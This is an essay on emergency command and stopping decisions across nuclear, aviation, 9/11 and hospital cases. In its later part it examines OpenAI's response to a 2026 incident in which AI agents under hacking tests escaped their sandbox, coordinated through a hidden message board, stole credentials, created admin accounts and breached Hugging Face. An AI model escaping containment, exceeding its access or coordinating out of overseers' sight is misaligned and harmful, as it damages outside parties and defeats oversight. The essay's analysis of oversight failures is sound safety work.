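An automatic reactor trip works whether or not anyone obeys a rule, but it is expensive. A research director at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory said it could cost more than a million dollars a day. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tracker on an industry jobs site, shows that reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to full power. Together, these figures suggest that a trip costs around $11 million. This estimate is rough because a reactor can sell some electricity while it returns to full power, and a few long repairs may raise the average.

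Reactor trips used to be common. In 1980 the median US plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). By 2000 the median had been zero for three years. The national total, including manual trips, fell from 285 in 1988 to about a sixth of that by 2019.

The decline was uneven. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives 0.64 automatic trips per reactor in 1999, 0.75 in 2003 and 0.29 in 2008.

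At 11 days per trip, a plant that trips seven times a year would lose 77 days of full-power operation annually, while a plant that trips once every two years loses an average of five and a half. Over the same period the plants became much more productive, and in 2018 US reactors generated 93.4 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year.

NEI attributes the fall in trips partly to better equipment management, including a search for single parts whose failure could shut down the plant. Owners could also reduce trips by making the protection system less sensitive, so the falling count does not by itself show that plants became safer. NEI cites the NRC's risk models, in which better equipment and fewer disturbances cut the estimated risk of core damage by a factor of three to seven at a range of plants. This is evidence that plants did not simply trade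 safety for output, though it comes from a trade association and describes modeled risk.

The record suggests that an organisation can keep a sensitive automatic stop without too many shutdowns by removing the faults that trigger it. US plants took about two decades to do this. An AI developer might do it faster, because it could restart a paused training run from a saved copy without repairing a turbine or a pump. But if the developer cannot explain what triggered the stop, the investigation could take longer than the restart.

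The way a regulator counts stops can also discourage people from ordering them. The NRC calculates each reactor's trip rate as

unplanned trips in the past year × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran.

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and tripped three times has a rate of 2.6. A fourth trip would raise it to 3.5, above the threshold of 3 at which the NRC may increase its oversight. Manual trips also count, so some industry representatives warned that an operator might hesitate to shut down the reactor when necessary.

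According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020), the agency tested a replacement for its trip measure for six months but kept the original, partly because the new measure would probably have missed some trips. The industry is now asking the NRC to drop a separate measure of trips with complications. Riti argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026) that the main trip rate and routine inspections already cover those events.

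### How the NRC scores drills

After a reactor trips, people still have to classify the emergency, warn the authorities and recommend protective action. Appendix E to Part 50 requires every plant to exercise its emergency plan every two years and to hold other drills in between. State and local authorities take part in the main exercises. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an attack on the plant, an accident with little or no release of radiation, and an accident that starts in or quickly reaches either of the two highest emergency classes.

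The NRC's main drill indicator covers those three tasks. Each time staff have to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective action counts as one opportunity. They succeed if they do it accurately and on time, generally within 15 minutes. The plant scores itself, and NRC inspectors can check the records. The score is

successful opportunities ÷ all opportunities over two years.

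A full-scale drill typically provides eight opportunities, and operators' training sessions add more. The NRC estimated that a plant with one reactor would have about 60 a year. If staff at such a plant failed 13 out of 120 over two years, the score would be

107 ÷ 120 = 89.2 percent.

A score of at least 90 percent is green, which means the plant can correct its own weaknesses under routine inspection. This plant would be in the white band and receive extra oversight. A score below 70 percent is yellow.

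A second indicator measures the percentage of people assigned to key emergency posts who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years. The thresholds are 80 and 60 percent, which some NRC inspectors considered too lenient. The agency wanted this indicator because a plant could otherwise use the same few people every time and coach them through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counted.

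At the end of 2019, every operating US plant was green on all the NRC's performance indicators, according to NEI, which means that plants were reporting at least 90 percent success in drills and at least 80 percent participation. When nearly every plant passes, the colours are little help in judging which plants are better prepared.

The 90 percent threshold rests on weak statistics. The NRC reviewed exercise reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that staff had succeeded unless an inspector had recorded a significant problem. It counted 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 percent. It then estimated normal variation as the square root of the success rate, or 9.7 percentage points, and conceded that this might not be mathematically rigorous.

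The usual formula gives a far smaller figure. For a plant with a true success rate of 96.4 percent and 120 independent opportunities, the standard deviation is

√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. A fall to 92 percent would then be unusual and would mean that staff were failing more than twice as often as before, but the plant would stay green. Failures in real drills tend to cluster, so the true variation is probably larger than 1.7 points.

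A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. If the plant at 89.2 percent added 40 opportunities and succeeded in all of them, it would reach

147 ÷ 160 = 91.9 percent

and return to green. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that counted, but decided that extra practice was what it wanted from a struggling plant. That makes sense as an incentive to train. It also means that the score may say more about how much a plant has practised than about how its staff would perform without warning.

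Real emergencies go into the same calculation as drills (NEI, 2019). This prevents a plant from leaving out a poor response to a real emergency, but the combined figure can still hide it. If staff made two mistakes during a real event and none in 118 drill opportunities, the plant would report 98 percent.

### What drills can show

Drills let an organisation observe an emergency response that may otherwise never happen. They can show how long staff take to reach the person in charge and whether that person knows what they may do without approval. A timed drill in which nobody can find the right telephone number is good evidence of a problem, but a successful drill is weaker evidence of readiness because the participants usually know they are being watched and may have slept well, read the procedures and cleared their diaries.

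Regulators have tried to limit these effects. Appendix E requires scenarios that participants cannot anticipate. Under the joint planning criteria of 1980, some exercises were to start at night and some were to be unannounced. But people still write the scenarios, usually to test an emergency plan, so they tend to invent accidents that the plan covers.

*Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft from the industry group NEI, would score results more directly. One objective is to return the reactor to a safe and stable condition. Another requires staff to devise their own timely repairs when the procedures are not enough. A plant would stay green if it missed no more than one objective in two years. The repair objective would test improvisation, which the current indicator does not, but someone would still have to invent a problem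 that the procedures cannot solve.

Nobody has been able to check drill scores against the outcome that matters most, a core meltdown, because no US power reactor has had one since 1979. When the NRC tested the drill indicator on data from 70 plants, the plants with low scores were generally those where the agency already thought emergency preparedness was getting worse. The NRC had derived the scores from its own inspection reports, so the test mainly compared two sets of its own judgements.

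An AI developer starting its own drills could avoid some of these weaknesses by choosing the shift at random, giving no warning and having outsiders write the scenario. It should also report real incidents separately from drills, however few there are.

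## What accident investigations found about command

Drills mostly test responses to accidents that somebody has imagined, while real accidents also test what people do when the plan doesn't fit. Official investigators can often reconstruct those actions minute by minute from recordings, logs and interviews. Their reports show who had the authority to act, what prompted them to use it, and which of the five features of emergency command worked.

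### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, and within eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed again almost at once but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had closed.

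Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, an operator switched one pump off and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute. The crew had been trained not to overfill the system, and their gauge showed a high water level. The reading was misleading because steam was forming around the fuel and pushing water towards the gauge. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water.

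The default-to-safe equipment therefore worked, but the people in charge turned it down because they had misread the accident. They also had trigger criteria. One procedure required them to close a backup valve if the pipe below the relief valve reached 130°F, and another listed 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F, but the crew dismissed the reading because a small leak had kept the pipe at around 200°F before the accident. An AI developer's monitoring could fail in the same way if staff work for weeks with an alarm that is always on.

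Someone closed the backup valve at 6:22, but it is unclear whose idea it was. It may have come from the reactor supplier's representative, who had asked about the valve in a conference call, or from a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. Neither had spent the night working from the wrong diagnosis. One operator, however, testified that the crew had run out of other ideas.

Staff declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00. The station manager arrived a few minutes later, took command and gave each senior employee a separate job. The emergency organisation formed about three hours after the first pump failed, when much of the core was already out of the water. The plant's call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the NRC learned of the accident only when the office opened at 7:45.

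The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. The industry had studied sudden breaks in huge pipes, which automatic equipment has to handle, but neglected small leaks that develop slowly and that people have to respond to correctly.

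After operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in an earlier incident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. The engineer urged that operators receive clear instructions, but nobody had sent any by the time the crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake thirteen months later.

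The commission found "almost total confusion" outside the plant. Two days into the accident, some NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. Over the weekend, others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor was about to explode. Very little radiation escaped, and the commission judged that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, to which the officials' mistakes had contributed. It wanted a single federal agency to take charge of planning for and responding to such emergencies.

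The accident also led to the symptom-based procedures that US plants now use. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* judged the new procedures promising in theory but raised the concern that very different accidents can share symptoms. Point Lepreau in Canada, like Westinghouse plants, also kept procedures for particular events, according to *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues.

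### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority to act but misunderstood the problem. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the man running the response on site understood what the reactor needed and was doing it, but his superiors told him to stop.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off almost all power to four of its reactors. Masao Yoshida, the site superintendent, led the response at the plant. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had its own emergency headquarters in Tokyo, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan headed the government's emergency headquarters.

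Shortly after midnight, Yoshida ordered preparations to vent Unit 1, which meant releasing radioactive steam before the pressure broke the containment. Staff did not confirm that venting had worked until about 2:30 p.m., more than 14 hours later. Some of the delay occurred because TEPCO sought the government's agreement and then waited for nearby residents to leave. Much of it was due to conditions at the plant. Without power, workers had to open valves by hand in the dark, and high radiation forced one team to turn back.

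Kan flew to the plant that morning and questioned Yoshida. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up, later criticised the prime minister's office for distracting people on site and confusing the line of command.

That evening, with fresh water running out, Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into Unit 1. According to TEPCO, its headquarters decided to suspend the pumping because managers felt they could not continue without the prime minister's approval and assumed he and his staff were still debating it. The company's liaison at the prime minister's office expected to negotiate a quick agreement. Yoshida considered the water vital and kept it flowing. He quietly told a colleague to ignore the order, then announced over the video link that the pumping would stop.

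On this account, managers at headquarters were guessing what a more senior person might want, not passing on a refusal, and they treated the guess as a limit on their own authority. Pre-delegated authority is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the post-holder's superiors also know that the decision is no longer theirs.

Critics accused TEPCO of hesitating to inject seawater because it can ruin a reactor. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* rejects the charge and argues that once fresh water ran out, seawater was the only conceivable choice. The company was defending its own conduct, and an outsider can't easily tell how much the prospect of losing the reactor influenced the decision.

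Yoshida's decision was sound given what he knew, but it probably achieved less than is commonly thought. Later analyses indicate that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had melted before the seawater arrived, and that much of the water never reached the reactor. His method also misled headquarters, which believed for a time that the reactor was getting no water. Any decision it made on that basis would have been wrong. An engineer at an AI company who secretly keeps a shutdown in force would mislead colleagues in the same way.

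### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on converging paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had working collision-avoidance systems, and RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, an academic synopsis, notes that the crews saw each other. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry.

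The conflicting orders came within seconds of each other:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both systems warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The onboard systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew descended, as their system instructed. In the Tupolev, a first officer sat behind the two pilots, both senior to him, and could not take the controls from his seat. He pointed out that the system said "climb". One of the pilots replied that the controller was guiding them down. The first officer questioned this and, shortly before the collision, said again that the system was telling them to climb.

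The Tupolev's crew had two sources of authority and no clear rule for choosing between them. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU criticised ambiguous international rules on collision-avoidance orders, which national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently. The BFU concluded that "only one procedure can be permitted", in which crews must obey the onboard system without delay and then tell the controller.

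The controller did not know that the onboard systems had issued any orders. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for the airspace, had tolerated this practice for years. Part of his own conflict-warning equipment was off for maintenance. Controllers at Karlsruhe in Germany saw the danger on their screens in time and tried repeatedly to telephone him, since he alone had authority over the two aircraft. They could not reach him because the main telephone system was also down for maintenance and the backup did not work.

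### Landing every aircraft on September 11

On September 11, 2001, air traffic managers in the United States grounded civilian aircraft nationwide, which nobody had rehearsed, and it went well. The government had Cold War plans for this, but AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reported that the government had not publicly acknowledged a field test of them since 1962. The managers took similar measures without formally invoking a plan.

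By 9:25 a.m. on September 11, 2001, hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center, and a third was missing. A manager at the FAA's Command Center asked headquarters whether to stop all departures nationwide. The 9/11 Commission found that the Command Center gave the order itself while executives were still discussing it. At 9:42, the Command Center learned that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. About 4,500 did so without incident. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), drawing on FAA records, reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

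It was Sliney's first day in the job. At a 9/11 Commission (2004) hearing, a commissioner suggested that, at least on one level, the two decisions had not been his to make. Sliney answered, "I believed I had the authority", and explained that he was responsible for the safe operation of the airspace. Monte Belger, who had been the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed with him. Managers ordered smaller ground stops every day, and the national one differed only in scope.

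The landing order was new, but it probably succeeded largely because controllers land aircraft every day and pilots know how to divert. An AI developer could similarly prepare for a company-wide halt by having staff regularly pause individual training runs and revoke individual agents' access.

The FAA handled requests for military help much less well. Under the hijacking protocol, getting fighter aircraft required controllers to notify their supervisors and the report to go up to headquarters. A coordinator there would contact the Pentagon, which would seek approval from the defence secretary's office. The protocol was designed for hijackings in which the aircraft would be easy to identify and there would be time for all these steps.

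At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, the fourth hijacked aircraft. The Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 the Command Center raised the question with headquarters again, and an official there said that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help by 10:03, when the aircraft crashed after passengers fought back against the hijackers.

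Controllers in Boston had ignored the protocol earlier that morning and called the military directly about the first hijacking. This gave the air defenders nine minutes' notice, the most they had for any of the four aircraft, but the fighters still took off only after that aircraft had hit its target. A quicker request about United 93 might therefore have changed nothing, but the protocol made one very unlikely.

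The uncertainty lasted for years. Sliney told the same hearing about an unidentified aircraft that had recently approached New York at about 300 knots. When the military asked whether he was requesting fighters, he wasn't sure he was allowed to. It took him several minutes to find out that he was, and by then the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a photography flight.

### The Pentagon and the World Trade Center

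The 9/11 Commission also compared the rescue operations on the ground. At the Pentagon, the Arlington County Fire Department took command at 9:41, four minutes after the aircraft hit. The incident commander could see the damage clearly from the command post. At 9:55 he ordered everyone away from the impact area because part of the building was about to collapse. It fell two minutes later without injuring any responders.

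*Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, calls the emergency response at the Pentagon mainly a success. It credits the Incident Command System (ICS), trust between the agencies and a regional approach. Many of the fire and police agencies had already worked and trained together. The response still had problems, including overloaded radio channels and people who turned up without the commander's knowledge.

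New York also had a written directive, updated by the mayor in July 2001, that named an agency as incident commander for each type of emergency. But the fire and police departments had not accepted the arrangement. Each considered itself operationally independent, and on September 11 they ran separate command posts.

By 8:57 on September 11, 2001, fire chiefs had decided that everyone should leave both World Trade Center towers. Nobody told the operators answering 911 calls, who often advised callers over the next hour to stay where they were. The operators were following the standard rule for fires in tall buildings, where an evacuation can injure people and most occupants are safer staying put. The rule was dangerous in this fire, but the operators had no information that would have led them to abandon it.

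When the South Tower collapsed at 9:59, a police officer at one command post saw it fall and ordered the police rescue teams out of the North Tower. Many fire chiefs did not learn of the collapse for 30 minutes or more, although a fireboat crew had reported it at once on a fire department channel. Police officers leaving the North Tower said some firefighters ignored their advice to get out. The North Tower collapsed at 10:28. In all, 343 firefighters died that day.

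The commission was cautious about treating this as strong evidence for unified command. It described the two experiences as "not comparable", because the Pentagon responders had a single site, close to the ground and easy to secure. In the North Tower, at least 24 of at most 32 fire companies received the instruction to leave, but many of their members stayed to help others or regroup. The commission found too many variables to say how many deaths resulted from poor coordination between the police and fire departments. It could establish more firmly that some information, such as the decision to evacuate, never reached people who needed it.

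### Martha Mills, 2021

In July 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She was taken to King's College Hospital in London, one of three national centres for children with such injuries, and developed sepsis there. Her parents repeatedly raised concerns, and her mother told doctors she feared Martha would go into septic shock over the bank holiday weekend. The doctors did not move Martha to intensive care in time.

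The inquest into Martha Mills's death heard that clinicians had missed several opportunities to refer her to intensive care, and the coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had been moved there earlier (Patient Safety Learning, *Girl, 13, likely to have survived if moved to intensive care*). In June 2025 a medical tribunal found that a consultant should have referred her when she showed several "high-risk indicators" of sepsis days before she died (Pilling, 2025, *Consultant should have referred Martha Mills to intensive care, tribunal rules*).

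The hospital had both the specialists and the intensive-care beds. Its own investigation found that Martha's care "fell down between" the children's liver doctors and the children's intensive-care doctors, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2022). King's had planned for intensive-care staff to seek out sick children on other wards, but the programme had stalled, partly because of the pandemic. Martha's transfer therefore depended on the judgement of the doctors already treating her, and her parents had no way to bypass them. Their campaign for one led to Martha's Rule.

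### Patterns across the cases

| Case | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling | The crew overrode the cooling and dismissed a written trigger |
| Fukushima Daiichi | A site leader willing to act | Headquarters did not treat the decision as his |
| Überlingen | The onboard systems' coordinated orders | No single rule on whom to obey |
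| US airspace | Managers' everyday authority to stop flights | Requests for military help had to go up to headquarters |
| Pentagon | One commander, with agencies used to working together | Radios and control of arrivals |
| World Trade Center | Evacuation of most people below the impact zones | Shared command and information |
| Martha Mills | Specialist care was available in the building | No independent route to intensive care |

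In most of these cases, someone recognised the danger or had the vital information in time to use it, as the Babcock & Wilcox engineer, the Karlsruhe controllers and Martha's parents did. Better detection would have helped them less than a way to reach someone who could act and would take them seriously.

People also used their authority fastest when they had already used it on a smaller scale, as Sliney and the Arlington commander had. Requests for unusual steps, such as sending fighters, tended to stall as people passed them up to their superiors. Giving someone authority in writing may therefore help little if they have never used it.

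The cases do not support a simple rule about obedience. The crews at Three Mile Island and in the Tupolev acted against automatic safety systems, with disastrous results. Yoshida and the Boston controllers disobeyed instructions or protocol, and most people would now say they were right. One difference is that Yoshida and the controllers added protection, by cooling a reactor or calling for help, whereas the Three Mile Island crew removed it. An AI developer could write this distinction into its rules by letting almost anyone halt an agent or keep it halted, but requiring evidence and a second person's agreement to restart it or switch off a monitor.

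Such a rule works only when people can tell which action is safer. The Tupolev's pilots thought descending would avoid a collision, and the 911 operators thought callers were safer staying where they were. Halting an AI agent will usually be safer, but perhaps not if the agent is running something people depend on, such as a hospital's computer network.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators judge decisions already knowing how they turned out. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged "the unfair perspective afforded by hindsight", which is hard to avoid. If the seawater had made matters worse at Fukushima, investigators might have described Yoshida as a manager who deceived his superiors in a crisis. Witnesses also know the outcome, and many have a reputation or a legal position to protect.

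Investigators also mostly study failures, which can distort any comparison. Suppose that 100 emergencies have one clear commander and 5 of them end in disaster, while 10 have divided command and 2 end in disaster. These figures are invented. The disaster rate is 5 percent with a clear commander and 20 percent without one, but someone who read only the disaster reports would find that

5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71 percent

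of the disasters had a clear commander, and might conclude that clear command was dangerous. The mistake can also run the other way. Investigators find confused communication after almost every disaster, but it may be nearly as common in emergencies that end well. Even the Pentagon response, a success, had serious communication problems.

Near-misses would help to fill the gap, because they are more common than disasters and include the times when something worked. But they are useful only if someone examines them and shares the findings in time. In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of its onboard system's instruction to climb. The pilots' last-moment swerve injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators studied the event carefully, but the international rules had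 not changed by the time of the Überlingen collision.

Investigators study most near-misses far less closely than accidents. They have examined the Tupolev crew's last minute second by second, but know almost nothing about the crews in the European radar data who also steered against their onboard system's instructions and landed safely.

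## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes a table of events timed to the minute. Outsiders can therefore time much of the company's response, as investigators did for the crews and the controller at Überlingen.

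The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times.

### Three warnings before 11 July

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say in its report which team this was, whom the team told, or whether anyone proposed stopping the work.

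The delay that followed left a fault unrepaired, and it may also have affected the model that later drove the attack, which was in training during these weeks. OpenAI later found that, in one of the training runs behind that model, agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Unlike a deteriorating patient, a model in training can learn such behaviour while nobody calls for help.

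On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability, in which agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. An alarm about hacking may have seemed unremarkable during a hacking test, much as fast breathing can come to seem normal on a lung ward.

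Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders investigated and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, they took it offline and revoked the agents' access. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The responders had closed the routes they knew about, but the agents searched for and found another. OpenAI's responders had identified a cause in the software, as nuclear staff identify a cause before an ordinary restart, but nobody had shown that the agents would stay within their limits when the tests restarted.

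### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know the message board existed or see the significance of the agents' messages. Some of their colleagues already knew about the board. The internal team had seen it in late May, and incident responders had described it in June.

On 27 June the alarm worked and responders came, but the message board did not lead them to stop the test, and their finding did not reach the leaders who needed it a week later. This differs from what hospital researchers call "failure to call". A handover briefing on 5 July, like those fire commanders give, might have changed the decision to resume.

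OpenAI judged these events slightly differently in two documents that it published on the same day. In the technical report, it says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post for a wider audience, says "should" instead of "could" and accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The post mentions the late-May sighting but leaves out the alarm of 27 June and the advice to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report more bluntly, saying that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

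### From the alarm to the stop

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted until 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Nothing in its report suggests that anyone at OpenAI yet suspected the company's own agents.

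At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity involving the accounts of the same internal service. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, which was

17:37 − 12:03 = 5 hours 34 minutes

after the alarm. It was a Sunday, and the alarm came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July had also come at a weekend. OpenAI does not say how many people were on duty or whether the timing slowed them down.

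At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alarm, the agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. Stopping the agents sooner would probably have prevented some of this.

The responders did get one important thing right when they began stopping the tests before they knew that the agents had attacked another company. They acted on abnormal behaviour without waiting for a full diagnosis. By the early hours of 20 July, they had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

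OpenAI's staff discovered the connection with Hugging Face later that day, almost by accident. They found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

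OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Shutting down the model took longer:

- By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family and locked away the weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model, and of others derived from it.
- On 29 July, staff shut down one more saved version from the same family, which they had missed because it was little used.

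The last item shows why carrying out a stop includes checking that it worked. For six days, the company's records listed the whole family as off while one version was still running.

### Where the time went

The delays fall into the five steps from first sign to safe state, though where some of them belong is a matter of judgement.

| Period | Delay | Step | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
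| Late May to 27 June | About 32 days | Convene | A team had seen the internet access, but no stop followed |
| 27 June to 5 July | About 8 days | Decide | Responders had traced the activity, and on-call staff advised against stopping |
| 8 July, 00:06, to 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours | Detect | Agents were back on the internet, and nobody had noticed |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognise | Responders were investigating the alarm |
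| 19 July to 25 July | About 6 days | Carry out | Staff stopped the tests and then all work on the model |

If the late-May sighting was on about 26 May, the total is

32 + 8 + 11.5 + 0.2 + 6 ≈ 58 days.

This leaves out the two days after 5 July in which the agents' route to the internet was closed.

Convening was the longest delay, at 32 of the 58 days. This classification assumes that the internal team realised in May that the problem was serious. If it did not, the 32 days count as a delay in recognition instead. In either case, OpenAI had a relevant sign for about 40 of the 58 days and did not stop the agents.

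If the count starts instead on 8 July, when the agents regained access to the internet, detection took about 98 percent of the time before responders began stopping the tests. The longer timeline points to what staff did with the warnings they already had, whereas the July events alone might suggest that OpenAI mainly needed better monitoring.

The delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alarm and the stop is the most precisely measured, but it made no difference to Hugging Face because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to act on the May sighting, the June alarm or the July outage, or detect the agents between 8 and 11 July.

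OpenAI's table also does not show how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes responders spent understanding the alarm, reaching someone who could order a stop and waiting for that person to decide. A nuclear crew has 15 minutes to declare an emergency, but it works from a list of readings that define one. OpenAI was still developing comparable triggers for misbehaving agents when it published its report.

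OpenAI has evidence that detection could have been faster. Before the incident, it used software to read many of its models' written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the software on the tests involved. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and adjusted the software to catch this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well the software would detect something new. An earlier alert also might not have led to a stop, since the one on 27 June did not.

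### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI allowed two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

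They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. At that speed, a response that takes days gives agents time to organise, try many approaches and share what works.

The investigators also found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. The attack may therefore have wound down because the tests were finishing, as well as because Hugging Face was containing it.

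METR could not check how OpenAI's staff had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal limits as 26 June to 13 July, but says that virtually all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Both periods began after the May sighting and ended six days before the alarm that led to the stop. The review also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned improvements, and METR did not see the company's technical report before publication.

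OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. The report's findings about the agents still seem reliable because they rest on a large body of raw records, but almost all the evidence about the delays inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

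Some of that evidence deserves considerable trust. OpenAI revealed the May sighting and the advice of 27 June even though both make it look worse. Its dates for the intrusion also match what Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The two companies' accounts differ on a smaller point, when they were first in contact. OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July, but The Decoder, citing Reuters and Wolf, reports that they did not communicate until around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI.

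OpenAI's account is much weaker on why people acted as they did. It includes no testimony from the on-call staff or the team that saw the internet access in May. Outside lawyers helped run the response, and the company has an interest in how readers judge it. Investigators of the September 11 attacks could question managers in public about who believed they had authority to act. Nobody has published comparable interviews with OpenAI's staff.

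The public account also grew over time. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. The statement did not mention the warnings in May and June or the incident of 5 July. A reader in July would have concluded that the company's main problem was a surprising new kind of attack. By the end of August, the public explanation also included missed warnings.

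In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, described outside researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed in its technical report that agents used other people's access keys on the site that month, but said it had no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Even if the events were unconnected, the May activity had already affected an outside company by the time OpenAI's internal team saw agents on the internet.

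### Warnings that reached the executives

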